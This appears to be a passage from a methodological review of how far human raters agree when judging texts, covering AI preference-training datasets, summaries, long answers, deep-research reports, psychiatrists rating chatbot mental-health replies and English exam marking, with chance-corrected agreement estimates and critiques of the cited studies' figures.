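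Raters can share a preference even when alpha is very low. By the Spearman-Brown formula, if a single rater's reliability is 0.04, the share of 80 raters who vote for one video has a reliability of about 0.77. People do lean the same way on these pairs, but so slightly that one person's choice reveals almost nothing about the shared preference. With the synthetic voices, using 15 raters raises the reliability from 0.01 to only 0.13.

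Agreement can be equally low when listeners rate clips one at a time, as in SOMOS, where it was 0.05. Like the ICC, alpha depends on how much the items differ, so a batch of similar recordings would have a low alpha even with careful listeners.

For DICES-350, Omar and colleagues also split the 123 raters by age, education, gender and race. Alpha within these groups ranged from 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.20 across all raters. If each group had its own shared view of what is safe, agreement within the groups would have been clearly higher.

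### ChaosNLI and the Loneliness dataset

ChaosNLI scores 0.28 and SummEval 0.60, although whether one sentence follows from another seems easier to check than the quality of a summary. Much of the gap comes from how ChaosNLI's items were selected. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) took the items with three possible labels from two older datasets with five labels per item. They kept only the items on which just three of the five raters had chosen the majority label, then collected 100 new labels for each. Because these items were picked for being disputed, their low alpha is weak evidence about agreement on the task in general.

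The new raters agreed more than the original ones. When five raters split three to two, 40% of pairs agree, and when they split three, one and one, 30% do. The new raters' alpha of 0.28 implies that 52% of pairs agreed, assuming the three labels were equally common. Some of the original splits were probably due to chance.

The Loneliness dataset has the highest alpha, even though its task sounds subjective. It is a student project from the Technion in Israel, published as *Loneliness Causes and Intensity* by Katsman, Segal and Kamienney. Raters scored 498 Reddit posts from 1 ("not lonely") to 5 ("extremely lonely"). The three creators rated the first 200 posts while developing and trying out the guidelines, and three fellow students rated the remaining 298.

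The students' ratings may not be independent. The dataset's description defines the final score as the average of the raters' scores, but post 42 has three ratings of 3 and a final score of 4.25. No three whole numbers average to 4.25. Other published rows from the same batch also have three identical ratings, often with a final score that doesn't match them. The three columns may repeat one score.

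If the whole batch contributes no disagreement, and scores vary about as much in each batch, an overall alpha of 0.90 implies about 0.75 for the creators' own 200 posts. *LonXplain* (Garg et al., 2023) reports a similar figure, a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72, for three trained postgraduates who looked for loneliness in Reddit posts after practising on three rounds of 40 posts. Agreement in the low 0.70s is high for a judgment about a stranger's feelings, and it suggests that training and a narrow question can make raters much more consistent.

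### Pairs with an objectively better answer

Zeng and colleagues designed LLMBar to exclude disagreements of taste. Each of its 419 pairs contains one answer that follows the instruction and one that departs from it. They drew 100 "natural" pairs from existing preference data, and altered or discarded any pair in which neither answer was objectively better. For the 319 "adversarial" pairs, they looked for wrong answers that seemed appealing. One method paired a weaker model's reply to the actual instruction with a strong model's polished reply to a similar instruction.

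Two authors who had not worked on the pairs judged a sample of 80. They agreed on 18 of 20 natural pairs and 57 of 60 adversarial pairs, or 94% overall (95% confidence interval: about 86% to 97%).

Zeng and colleagues contrast this with agreement of 63% on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, and 66% on AlpacaFarm, a collection of preference data. AlpacaFarm was one of their two sources for the natural pairs, so much of the 90% agreement on those pairs is due to filtering. Removing pairs without an objective winner removes most of the pairs on which people disagree. Zeng and colleagues' raters also differed, in that they were researchers applying a single criterion. The 94% is good evidence that people can agree almost completely when the question is narrow and has an answer, but it doesn't estimate how well they agree on instruction following in ordinary use, where many pairs have no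 clear winner.

The figures for the other benchmarks are less certain. Zeng and colleagues compare the 63% agreement on MT-Bench with a random baseline of 50%, but MT-Bench includes tie votes, which they removed for a different experiment. If the 63% counts ties as a third label, kappa may be nearer 0.44 than 0.26. They also quote 71.7% for FairEval, but that is the average accuracy of its raters, not agreement between them. Raters with that accuracy would agree only about 59% of the time on a two-way choice if their errors were independent.

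### The early preference-training papers

In the experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, raters picked the best of four texts, so random choice would give 25% agreement. A researcher and a paid rater agreed 44% of the time on a sentiment task and 38% on summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

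A year later, Stiennon and colleagues used choices between two options. Their researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time and with paid raters 77% of the time. Correcting for chance, assuming raters use all options equally, makes the two projects' agreement rates comparable.

Agreement among researchers is almost the same in both, at 0.47 for the four-way choices and 0.46 for the two-way ones. Agreement between researchers and paid raters rose from 0.17 on the earlier summaries to 0.54. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* attributes the rise to closer contact with the raters, who received detailed instructions, regular feedback and an open channel for questions. The texts also changed between the projects, so closer contact may not explain the whole increase, but the steady agreement among researchers suggests that the later task was not simply easier.

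The later project also produced the figures cited earlier, 65% agreement for close pairs and 80% for easy ones. When researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement reached about 95%. Discussion can help them notice an overlooked mistake or agree on what makes a good summary, but it also lets one person persuade another, so the 95% figure doesn't measure agreement between independent judgments.

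Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to select the raters who produced their training data. These raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, recruited from the same suppliers without the test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening was evidently not needed to reach agreement rates above 70%.

Agreement was lower for Anthropic's 2022 dataset. De Langis and colleagues report that Bai and colleagues, who created it, agreed with their raters 63% of the time. The task was broader than summarisation, because the raters compared chatbot replies to many kinds of requests.

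### Two relabellings of the Anthropic data

Each pair in the Anthropic data has only one label, so the data can't be used to measure how often raters agree. De Langis and colleagues took 1,000 pairs from the helpfulness part, leaving out the longest, and had three people recruited online judge each one. The new choices matched the original label 59% of the time. Alpha among the new raters was 0.25, which implies raw agreement of about 62.5%.

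In the simplest model, where every pair has a better reply and all errors are independent, these figures imply that the new raters were right on 75% of pairs and the original labels on 68%. Differences in taste could produce the same figures even if no rater made an error.

The study also recorded how raters read, by blurring the text and having them uncover it with the mouse. They often skipped the ends of replies, especially of the reply they went on to reject. Raters who agreed reread text more often, while those who disagreed switched between the two replies more often and read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds a word against 315. The two groups did not detectably differ in the share of words they uncovered, which is some evidence that skimming did not cause the disagreement. The switching and slower reading fit better with raters hesitating between replies of similar quality, although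 raters do not normally read through a moving window.

Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 graduate students label 720 pairs, half from the helpfulness part and half from the part about harmful requests. Two students labeled each pair. The instructions were deliberately general and let students decide what quality meant. Students could answer "no preference", and did so 20% of the time. The two students gave the same answer on 59% of pairs, or 81% if "no preference" counts as agreeing with any answer.

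Chance agreement explains most of the difference. Given how often the students used each option, chance alone would produce 36% agreement by the strict count and 68% by the lenient one. Corrected for chance, the students' agreement is 0.36 by the strict count and 0.40 by the lenient one. The 59% match between de Langis and colleagues' raters and the original labels comes from a two-way choice, where chance gives 50%, so it corrects to only 0.18. That is half the students' corrected strict figure, although the raw percentages are the same.

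### Limits of the comparison

The rows differ in more than whether an answer can be checked. The photos in CIFAR-10H and the voices in TTS-Preference also differ in medium, number of options, choice of raters and how similar the items are. Any of these could account for part of the gap between 0.88 and 0.01.

The choice of raters alone can greatly affect agreement rates. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023), crowdworkers agreed with one another on about 56% of labels, while trained annotators doing the same tasks agreed on about 79%. This 23-percentage-point gap is larger than the gap between the Anthropic data and the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues.

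Many studies don't report how well their raters agreed. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 recent conference papers in which people evaluated long texts written by models. Only 46% of all the papers, and 51% of those that reported using more than one rater, gave a figure for agreement. Nearly a quarter did not give the number of raters, and about half did not include the raters' guidelines. Some authors kept only the items on which all raters agreed, which improves the labels but hides how often people disagree. If authors are also more likely to publish high figures than low ones, published figures will overstate agreement on open-ended tasks.

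Mei and colleagues also measured their own agreement on yes-or-no questions, mostly about whether a paper reported a particular detail. The three junior raters matched the lead authors' consensus 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. A reader could settle these questions by looking in the paper, and the raters had been training for three weeks.

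## Factual, stylistic and long-form judgments compared within one study

Studies that keep the raters and texts the same and change only the question come closer to isolating open-endedness than comparisons between datasets do.

### Several questions about one text

Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, had three raters compare two answers to each of 396 writing requests. The same model wrote both answers, but for one it was also given a sample of a particular author's writing. Raters said which answer better covered the requested content, which was closer to the author's style, and which they would use to develop an answer of their own ("copy-editing preference"). Raw agreement was 0.779 on content, 0.641 on style and 0.400 on copy-editing preference.

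This order is consistent with people agreeing less as the question becomes more personal, but the rating form may have produced some of it. Raters could also answer "both" or "none", and "both" was the most common answer to all three questions. The two responses being compared answered the same request, so their content was almost bound to overlap, and much of the 0.779 is probably agreement that neither was better. On what appears to be the style question, the three raters picked a single winner in only 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 cases. At those rates, two raters would both decline to name a winner about 73% of the time by chance.

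The style and copy-editing questions also gave undecided raters more ways to disagree with each other than the content question. On style, a rater who saw no difference could answer that both responses resembled the author's writing or that they couldn't tell the styles apart. On copy-editing, they could answer that they would use either response or that they would combine the two. Some of the drop from 0.779 may therefore come from raters who had the same opinion but chose different options.

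The same raters repeated the exercise a month later on 129 items, and the order was the same, at 0.736, 0.615 and 0.385. The paper describes these figures both as comparing raters with one another and as comparing them with their own earlier answers, so it is unclear which is correct.

In *Automated Journalistic Questions* (Verhaverbeke, Gramaccia and Khoury, 2025), four students read about 250 French-language news articles from Quebec and copied out the passages that answered who, what, when, where, why and how. The agreement score for two students is the share of their copied passages that have a match in the other's list. If one student copies a politician's name and the other copies the same name plus a second one, two of the three passages match and the score is 0.67. Pairs of students scored between 0.41 and 0.66 on who, what, when and where, but only between 0.14 and 0.28 on why and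 how.

Students who copy different numbers of passages cannot match perfectly, but this does not explain their lower agreement on "how". Their averages on "how" ranged from 0.85 to 1.14 passages per article, which would still allow scores of about 0.85. Their averages on "who" varied more, from 1.17 to 1.80, yet they agreed better.

A more likely reason is that an article usually names the people and the date in its first lines, but may only imply the cause or spread it over several paragraphs. Two students can then score zero by copying different passages, even if both are acceptable. The scores measure how much people's selections overlap, and passages chosen at random from a whole article would barely overlap, so a score of 0.28 is much better than 28% agreement on a choice between two answers.

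In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) collected specific and general judgments of a model's answers to factual questions from the same 15 crowdworkers, who had Wikipedia passages to check the answers against. In one task the workers marked three kinds of error, and in the other they compared pairs of answers for overall quality. Two workers independently marked the errors in 300 of the answers.

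| Question | Unit judged | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent? | Part of a sentence | 83% | 0.66 |
| Is it false or impossible to verify? | Sentence | 92% | 0.82 at most |
| Does it leave out information? | Whole answer | 85% | 0.60 |

The last column gives rough estimates based on how often workers marked each error in the wider dataset. All three values are well above the 0.25 that de Langis and colleagues found for overall preferences between chatbot replies.

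Wu and colleagues report that their own workers also agreed less on overall preferences than on any of the three errors, but they don't say how much less. They attribute this to the errors being defined more concretely. The two answers in a pair may also have been hard to tell apart, since all the answers to a question came from the same model, and workers could declare a tie.

Judging whole sentences also helped, because workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. The 92% figure depends on asking only whether a sentence contains a false statement.

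### Checking one claim at a time

Agreement can be modest even on narrow factual questions. For *VeriTrail*, a method for tracing unsupported statements in AI-written text, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had five people check 560 claims from a model's answers to questions about the news. Four were freelancers who had passed a screening test, and one was an author of the paper. The freelancers checked each claim against nine or ten articles. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.49, which corresponds to raw agreement of about 80%, given that roughly three quarters of the claims had support.

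Raters could also flag a verdict as uncertain. Alpha was 0.68 on the 56% of claims that nobody flagged and 0.38 on the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the disputed claims and attributed some disagreements to mistakes and others to reasonable differences in how people read the claim or the evidence. Even for a definite question like "Is this claim supported?", the answer can depend on how strongly an article must imply the claim to count as supporting it.

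### Whole summaries and their parts

Summaries allow a direct comparison between judging a text as a whole and judging it fact by fact. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) broke human-written summaries into single facts, or "atomic content units", and crowdworkers checked whether each one appeared in a model's summary of the same text. The crowdworkers' agreement (alpha) was about 0.75, both for single facts and for the summary scores built from them. Liu and colleagues contrast this with 0.49 among crowdworkers for SummEval, where raters scored the quality of whole summaries.

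Smaller units account for only part of that difference. Liu and colleagues also cite 0.66 for RealSumm, an earlier dataset that already split summaries into small pieces of content. The question changed too, from how good a summary is to whether it contains a stated fact. The researchers wrote the list of facts themselves, using the human-written summary as the standard for what mattered, so the crowdworkers did not have to decide which facts belonged in a summary.

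When Liu and colleagues had raters judge summaries against the original text alone, without a reference summary, the scores had almost no correlation with scores based on the reference. They correlated strongly with raters' general preferences, which had nothing to do with the particular text and favoured longer summaries. The study therefore gained reliability by asking a narrower question, but the answers poorly predict which summary people would prefer.

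*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of rating how faithful a summary is to its source, differing only in the unit judged. Three raters either scored the whole summary or marked each clause as faithful or not, with the share of faithful clauses as the score. The study used 120 summaries, averaging a little over 200 words, of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers.

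On a 100-point scale, the average standard deviation between raters was 14.0 points for whole summaries and 7.8 for clauses. The difference was largest on the stories (18.5 against 6.8), but the whole-summary scores for the stories came from an earlier project, so the raters differed as well as the unit they scored. On the biomedical papers, where Krishna and colleagues collected both sets of ratings, the figures were 11.8 and 7.3.

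Some of the improvement comes from averaging. A summary of this length contains perhaps twenty clauses. If a rater misjudged each one independently with a probability of 10%, the rater's score for the summary would vary by about 6.7 points, close to the 6.8 observed on the stories. A rater who scores the summary as a whole makes only one judgment, so there are no other judgments to offset a mistake.

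Krishna and colleagues also calculated the effect of having each rater mark a different random half of the clauses. The spread rose by 30% to 40%. Averaging half as many independent judgments would raise it by 41%, but here part of the rise comes from raters seeing different clauses. On the biomedical papers, when raters marked 30% of the clauses or fewer, whole-summary scores were more consistent than clause-based scores.

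The low spread does not seem to have come from every summary receiving nearly the same score. For the same number of summaries, clause scores gave much more precise estimates of how well automatic metrics track human judgment, and both methods ranked the summarisation systems in the same order.

In a separate test of how well people judge single clauses, Krishna and colleagues inserted errors into 50 clauses and mixed them with 50 unaltered ones. Raters without highlighting to guide them were right 93% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71. Independent errors at that accuracy would give a kappa of 0.74, so there is little sign that raters shared errors. Inserted errors, such as a wrong name or an added "not", may be easier to find than the ones models make.

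### Experts comparing long answers

Breaking an answer into facts leaves out much of what makes it good. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired experts in seven fields to compare whole answers to questions that people had asked on Reddit. The experts compared either a popular human answer with a less popular one, or a human answer with one from GPT-3, a language model released in 2020. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph to justify their choice.

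In the four fields with more than one expert, Fleiss' kappa was 0.40 in economics, 0.50 in physics, 0.52 in biology and 0.65 in history. Each figure is based on only 20 pairs. A kappa of 0.40 means the two economists agreed on about 14 of the 20, and with so small a sample the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.7. The study supports the claim that experts often disagree about long answers, but it has too few pairs to rank the fields by agreement.

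Xu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to experts valuing different qualities, not to a failure by either expert. The written justifications make this plausible. In a sample of 50, experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times, but they also cited completeness, ease of understanding and several other qualities. Crowdworkers in an earlier project mentioned accuracy in 20 of 50 justifications and gave more weight to brevity and specific detail, though they had judged different questions. In both groups, how easy the answer was to follow decided the choice most often, and that depends on the reader.

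### Deep-research reports

The longest texts in these comparisons are reports from "deep research" systems, which search the literature and answer a question with citations. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) examined human judgments of such reports for ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. They hired five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree.

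For each of 200 questions, two experts each read reports from three of six systems and ranked them with gold, silver and bronze medals, with ties allowed. Ranking one set of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes. Hwang and colleagues converted the rankings into comparisons of 600 pairs of reports, and the two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the pairs.

That figure counts a pair as a disagreement if one expert declared a tie and the other chose a winner. Hwang and colleagues write that agreement rises to 82.9% if such pairs receive half credit. This cannot be right, because half credit would raise 55.0% only to 77.5% even if every disagreement involved a tie. The number makes sense if those pairs received full credit. In that case, the experts chose opposite winners on 17.1% of pairs, and half credit would give about 69%.

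The paper does not give the share of ties, which is needed to correct the 55.0% agreement for chance. If ties made up between a seventh and a half of the verdicts, the corrected value is between 0.26 and 0.33. Dsouza and Kovatchev's students reached 0.36 on chatbot replies under an equally strict count. Experts who spent 45 minutes on three reports therefore agreed about as well as students comparing much shorter texts.

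Agreement was higher when the systems differed more in quality.

| Systems included | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|
| Best and worst | 73.1% |
| Best, third and worst | 64.1% |
| Three best | 57.0% |
| Two best | 55.3% |
| All six | 55.0% |

This pattern is expected if close pairs are harder to judge, but some of the difference between 73.1% and 55.3% could be chance, because each pair of systems was compared only about 40 times on average. The ranking of the systems also came from the same experts' judgments, so a system on which the experts happened to agree was more likely to end up first or last, which would inflate the figure in the top row.

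Agreement across all six systems is no higher than for the two best, which is odd because the full set also includes the easy pairs. Most of the other pairs must have been about as difficult as the closest one. Elicit contributed to this, as overall agreement rises to 57.0% without it. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports into a common format, which may not have suited Elicit's.

#### Near and deep expertise

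Hwang and colleagues tried to address low agreement in two further rounds by matching experts more closely to topics they knew. In the first, four of the experts chose questions close to their own field. In the second, all five wrote questions on topics they knew very well, often from their own research, and judged the reports that answered them. The study compared these experts only with an LLM judge, so it cannot show whether experts with deep knowledge of a topic agree more with one another.

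The LLM judge matched the experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of pairs in the first round and 57.3% in the second. The rounds had 60 and 75 pairs, so the difference could easily be chance. The second round also had different questions, an additional expert and one different system. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge resembles a near-expert more than a deep expert.

In a follow-up, deep experts and near-experts re-examined 151 passages where they and the LLM judge had disagreed about relevance. Both groups stood by their own verdicts about 15% to 17% of the time. Near-experts more often accepted the judge's verdict, while deep experts more often called the difference a matter of opinion. If that is typical, more knowledge makes people less willing to say that a disputed passage has a right answer.

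In the same rounds, experts also answered specific questions, such as whether a report covered everything they expected. The LLM judge's coverage score matched the near-experts' overall ranking on 25.0% of pairs, but matched their coverage ratings on 58.3%. For deep experts, the figures were 25.3% and 60.0%. Overall preference evidently depended on much more than coverage, and on different things for different people. One expert's rankings most closely followed their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another expert gave much more weight to whether the sources supported the claims.

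#### Similar benchmarks

Hwang and colleagues compare their result with results for other benchmarks of research reports. Four of these also report agreement between experts on overall preference: OpenScholar, DeepResearch Bench, ResearchQA and DeepResearchGym.

| Benchmark | Source of questions | Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement with LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Real users, computer science | 6 | 55.0% | 51.6% |
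| OpenScholar | Written for the benchmark, science | 3 | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Curated by experts, general | 4 | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | Synthetic, general | 3 | 84% | 75% |
| DeepResearchGym | Real users, general | 7 | κ 0.87 | κ 0.72 |

Hwang and colleagues attribute their lower figure partly to their strict treatment of ties and partly to the number and similarity of their systems. Giving ties half credit would raise their 55.0% to about 69%, so ties could account for most of the gap with OpenScholar and DeepResearch Bench. The number of systems is a weaker explanation, because DeepResearchGym compared seven and reports by far the highest agreement, equivalent to about 93% on a balanced choice between two options. Its systems may have differed more in quality. With results ranging from 55% to 93% for nominally the same task, there is no typical figure for long reports,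 and each percentage is hard to interpret without knowing which systems were compared and how ties were counted.

### Longer answers or closer answers

Experts might disagree about long reports because long texts are hard to judge, or because the reports they compare are about equally good. Hwang and colleagues' results somewhat favour the second explanation, since the same experts agreed more when the systems differed more in quality.

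There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that length matters by itself. Suppose that two answers each have n parts. On each part they differ in quality by a random amount with variance s, and a rater's judgment of the difference has an independent error with variance e. Over the whole answer, the real difference has variance n·s and the error has variance n·e. The reliability of the comparison is then

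n·s / (n·s + n·e) = s / (s + e)

and n cancels out. A longer answer gives the rater more chances to make a mistake, but it also gives more evidence about which answer is better. If one system is slightly better on every part, its lead grows faster than the error does, and longer answers should be easier to compare.

Length does reduce agreement if the error on each part grows, for example because raters tire, skip passages or forget the beginning by the end. If raters weight the parts differently, their disagreements follow a pattern and do not cancel out.

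Xu and colleagues' data are a small check on this. The human answers to history questions were the longest of any field, averaging 356 words in pairs with a model's answer, and history also had the highest kappa. But the model's history answers were much shorter, and experts preferred the human answer about three quarters of the time, so the choice was probably clear in many of those pairs.

In economics, two economists each judged ten pairs that included a model's answer, and 18 of their 20 votes went to the model, so they must have agreed on at least eight of those pairs. If they agreed on 14 pairs in total, they agreed on at most six of the ten pairs of human answers, where neither side had a consistent lead. Across all the fields, however, Xu and colleagues found more agreement on the human pairs than on pairs with a model's answer, so economics may be an exception.

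Closeness in quality cannot explain the *LongEval* result, because the summaries were the same under both methods. Raters were less consistent when they had to give 200 words a single score than when they scored individual clauses. This is evidence that judging a long text as a whole adds noise, though the averaging of clause scores makes it hard to say how much. Closeness also does not fully explain the disagreement over the deep-research reports, since experts disagreed on more than a quarter of the pairs even when comparing the best and worst systems.

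None of these studies varies length while keeping the difference in quality fixed. A study could give the same raters one section from each of two reports, and later the full reports, using pairs in which one report is better by the same margin in every section. If raters' errors on each section stayed the same size, agreement should be higher for the full reports. Lower agreement would suggest fatigue, skipped passages or differences in how raters weigh the sections.

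## Expert panels in professional work, psychiatry, exam marking and peer review

Specialists might agree where crowdworkers do not, because they know what to look for. The five experts who compared deep-research reports agreed about as well as students comparing chatbot replies, but they were a small panel in one field. Other professions offer more evidence, and exam boards and research funders have collected far more of it than any AI laboratory has.

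### Work products in 44 occupations

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and an average task would take a professional seven hours. Other experts in the same occupation then received the request and reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. Comparing a model's work with a human's took over an hour on average.

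Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time on the public subset of tasks, with half credit when one declared a tie and the other chose a winner. Under the same rule, the experts who compared deep-research reports would have agreed about 69% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues do not report a chance-corrected figure because they consider kappa and alpha less suited to scores that run from loss to tie to win, although weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can both handle such scores. The agreement can be roughly corrected for chance. If the experts never declared ties and chose each side equally often, chance alone would give 50% agreement, and the corrected value would be 0.42. If 30% of their verdicts were ties, chance would give 54.5%, and the corrected value would be 0.36.

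Agreement was highest for the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that weak models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's and is less likely to win. Both would raise agreement, but a low win rate does so partly by raising the agreement expected by chance. If a model loses 85% of its comparisons, two experts who judged at random, each marking it the loser 85% of the time, would agree 74.5% of the time.

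Experts may have disagreed because the work they compared differed in several respects at once. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on formatting and layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating correctly. An expert who cares most about how a slide deck looks could therefore choose differently from one who checks the arithmetic first, even if both studied the same two files for an hour. Vague instructions are unlikely to explain much of the disagreement, since experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified.

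The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. If the experts shared an opinion of AI-written work, recognising such work would have raised their agreement without improving their judgments.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot replies

Psychiatry is a harder test, because a bad answer can endanger someone and the results of a good one may take years to appear. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 replies to invented messages, written as if by people with mental health problems. The messages varied in how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. Four models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each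 wrote 90 of the replies.

The psychiatrists scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using a rubric that described each score in detail. They first spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales, rating practice examples and discussing where their ratings differed. They then rated the replies alone, without knowing which model had written each one.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
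|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

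All of these values are low. Even for active listening, the most reliable factor, only about 30% of the variance in one psychiatrist's scores came from differences between the replies.

Some of the disagreement arose because some psychiatrists were consistently harsher than others. Their average scores across all factors were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. The most lenient psychiatrist scored higher than the strictest in 52% of comparisons, lower in 15%, and the same in the rest.

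#### What the negative alpha means

Jafari and colleagues interpret the alpha of −0.203 for boundaries as structured disagreement, in which a high score from one psychiatrist went with low scores from the others. This is true of how high each psychiatrist scored overall, but not of how they ranked the replies. A difference in overall level can make alpha negative by itself. Suppose one rater gives every reply a 4 and another gives every reply a 2. Their scores differ by two points on every reply, while two scores drawn at random from the whole pool differ by two points only half the time and otherwise match. Observed disagreement is then twice the expected disagreement, and alpha is −1, even though neither rater ranked any reply above another.

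The real scores for boundaries were similar. The strictest psychiatrist, Expert C, gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies (92%). The most lenient, Expert A, mostly gave 3s, 4s and 5s. Jafari and colleagues stress that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4, but that is close to C's overall rate of 92%. The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, so on average the psychiatrists' rankings of the replies weakly agreed.

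In preference training, a rater who compares two answers applies the same standard to both, so consistent harshness cancels out. These psychiatrists might therefore have agreed more if they had chosen between pairs of replies. On boundaries, though, C would have seen little difference between most of the replies.

#### Suicide, self-harm and psychosis

Disagreement also varied with how dangerous a reply might be. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for a reply were from their average.

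| Danger | Average distance from the mean score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcing hallucinations | 0.602 |
| Supporting suicidal thoughts | 0.598 |
| Supporting self-harm | 0.566 |
| Going along with delusions | 0.564 |
| Reinforcing hopelessness | 0.495 |
| Punishing ADHD behaviour | 0.461 |

The paper describes suicide and self-harm as the categories with the most disagreement, but disagreement was slightly higher for hallucinations. Overall, psychiatrists disagreed most about psychosis, suicide and self-harm, where a mistake could do the most damage. The gap between suicide and ADHD was statistically significant but small, at 0.137 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.024 to 0.256).

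#### Three clinical outlooks

After the ratings were complete, Jafari and colleagues interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Expert A put safety first and generally passed a reply that avoided harm, even if it did little to help. Expert B gave most weight to whether the person would go on to seek help, and regarded a safe but cold reply as a failure because the person might close the chat and never try again. Expert C emphasised culture and circumstances, and wanted the model to be explicit about its limits because it lacks information about how isolated a user is or whom they could turn to.

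These outlooks led to different standards for the same factor. C thought a reply deserved a high score for boundaries only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help without posing as therapy.

### Is the psychiatrists' disagreement irreducible?

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is one of principle, which neither better measurement nor more raters can remove. They also call their result an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. The study proves that qualified experts can disagree widely after training on a detailed rubric, but three raters are too few to show that they always would.

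Because the study had only one psychiatrist for each outlook, it cannot show whether differences in their ratings come from outlook or from other traits of the individual. Expert C may be strict because of a concern with culture, or may be a strict marker who also cares about culture. A larger study could recruit several psychiatrists with each outlook and check whether they agree more with colleagues who share it. They might not, since raters in the DICES-350 safety dataset agreed about as much within demographic groups as across them.

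The psychiatrists also rated each reply only once, so the study cannot show how much of the disagreement came from individual psychiatrists being inconsistent. The interviews don't settle this, because people can describe coherent principles afterwards even if they applied them inconsistently.

The harm scores are also ambiguous, because Jafari and colleagues first describe 5 as the best score on every factor but later treat high scores on the two harm factors as meaning more harm. Expert C gave the highest scores on both, averaging 4.73 and 4.78. If high scores mean more harm, C thought nearly every reply was close to the most dangerous possible, which is hard to believe of mainstream chatbots. If 5 was the best score, C found the replies safer than the other two experts did, and so was not uniformly demanding.

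It seems that a more specific rubric could settle at least part of the dispute over boundaries. It could have separate items for whether the reply states that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. All three psychiatrists could probably agree on both, since they would only have to read the text. They would still disagree about whether the reminder is necessary, but the developer would see that disagreement, which is hidden when a 4 and a 2 are averaged, and could decide the question openly.

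Jafari and colleagues argue against resolving such differences by discussion, because experts who talk for long enough may converge on a position that none of them held independently. Evidence from grant review, discussed below, supports their argument.

A larger panel would estimate the profession's average view more precisely, but that view could still be wrong. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of psychiatry's standard diagnostic manual in which agreement between clinicians ranged from a kappa of 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis. They also cite a meta-analysis in which clinical judgments of suicide risk were only marginally better than chance.

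### School examinations

Exam marking allows a comparison of checkable and open-ended work within one profession. Examiners in England average 10 years of examining and 20 of teaching, according to Ofqual, the exams regulator. They mark to a written scheme after practising on sample scripts.

*Marking consistency studies*, by Holmes, Morin and colleagues, covered 23 papers from the 2016 and 2017 exams. Examiners who had marked these papers in the original exam season worked in teams of up to eight, and everyone in a team marked the same 100 scripts. The table shows how widely their marks for a whole script varied around those of the principal examiner, who sets the standard for a paper. GCSEs are exams for 16-year-olds, and AS and A levels are for older students.

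| Subject | Papers | Standard deviation of the difference, % of total marks |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics GCSE | 3 | 1.8–2.0 |
| Biology GCSE | 3 | 4.0–4.5 |
| English language GCSE | 4 | 6.3–11.7 |
| Economics A level | 2 | 7.6–9.6 |
| English literature GCSE | 4 | 8.9–14.3 |
| History AS | 3 | 10.2–14.8 |
| English literature AS | 4 | 9.8–15.8 |

Examiners agree more closely in mathematics than in history, as one would expect if agreement depends on whether an answer can be checked. On a 100-mark paper, an examiner's total would typically be within two marks of the principal examiner's in mathematics, but could easily be more than ten marks away in history.

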